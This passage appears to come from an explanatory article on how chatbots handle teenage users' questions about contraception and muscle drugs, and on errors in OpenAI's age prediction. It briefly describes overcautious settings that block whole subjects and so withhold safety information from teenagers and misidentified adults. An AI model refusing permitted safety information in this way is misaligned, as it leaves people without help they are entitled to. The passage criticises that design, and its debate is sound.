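Age matters more when the question is about a missed pill. A 17-year-old can get a full answer, including a comparison with methods that don't need remembering every day. A 13-year-old needs the same facts about the pill, but the chatbot should also ask gently whether anyone is pressuring her and encourage her to talk to a nurse, a doctor or another adult she trusts. Sex at that age can be a sign of abuse, especially if her partner is older, and she would be less likely to mention him if the chatbot refused to answer.

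A chatbot shouldn't tell a 13-year-old or a 17-year-old how to dose a muscle drug or get a stronger high. A 17-year-old may be ready to discuss how the muscle drug affects testosterone, why labels on products sold online are unreliable and what a doctor could test. With a 13-year-old, the chatbot could keep to a firm warning and an offer to write the first sentence of a conversation with an adult.

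Because OpenAI uses its teenage settings when a user's age is unknown, better rules for teenagers also make errors in age prediction less harmful. An adult mistaken for a teenager still gets every warning if the settings block only help with carrying out a risky activity. Settings that block whole subjects withhold safety information from that adult and from every teenager whose age the software gets right.

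The software can also make the opposite mistake and apply adult rules to a teenager. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult is in most danger if the adult version will write a dosing plan. A company could reduce that danger by withholding such plans from adults too. That would also cover 18-year-olds such as Nelson, but it would limit the choices of adults who want the plans.
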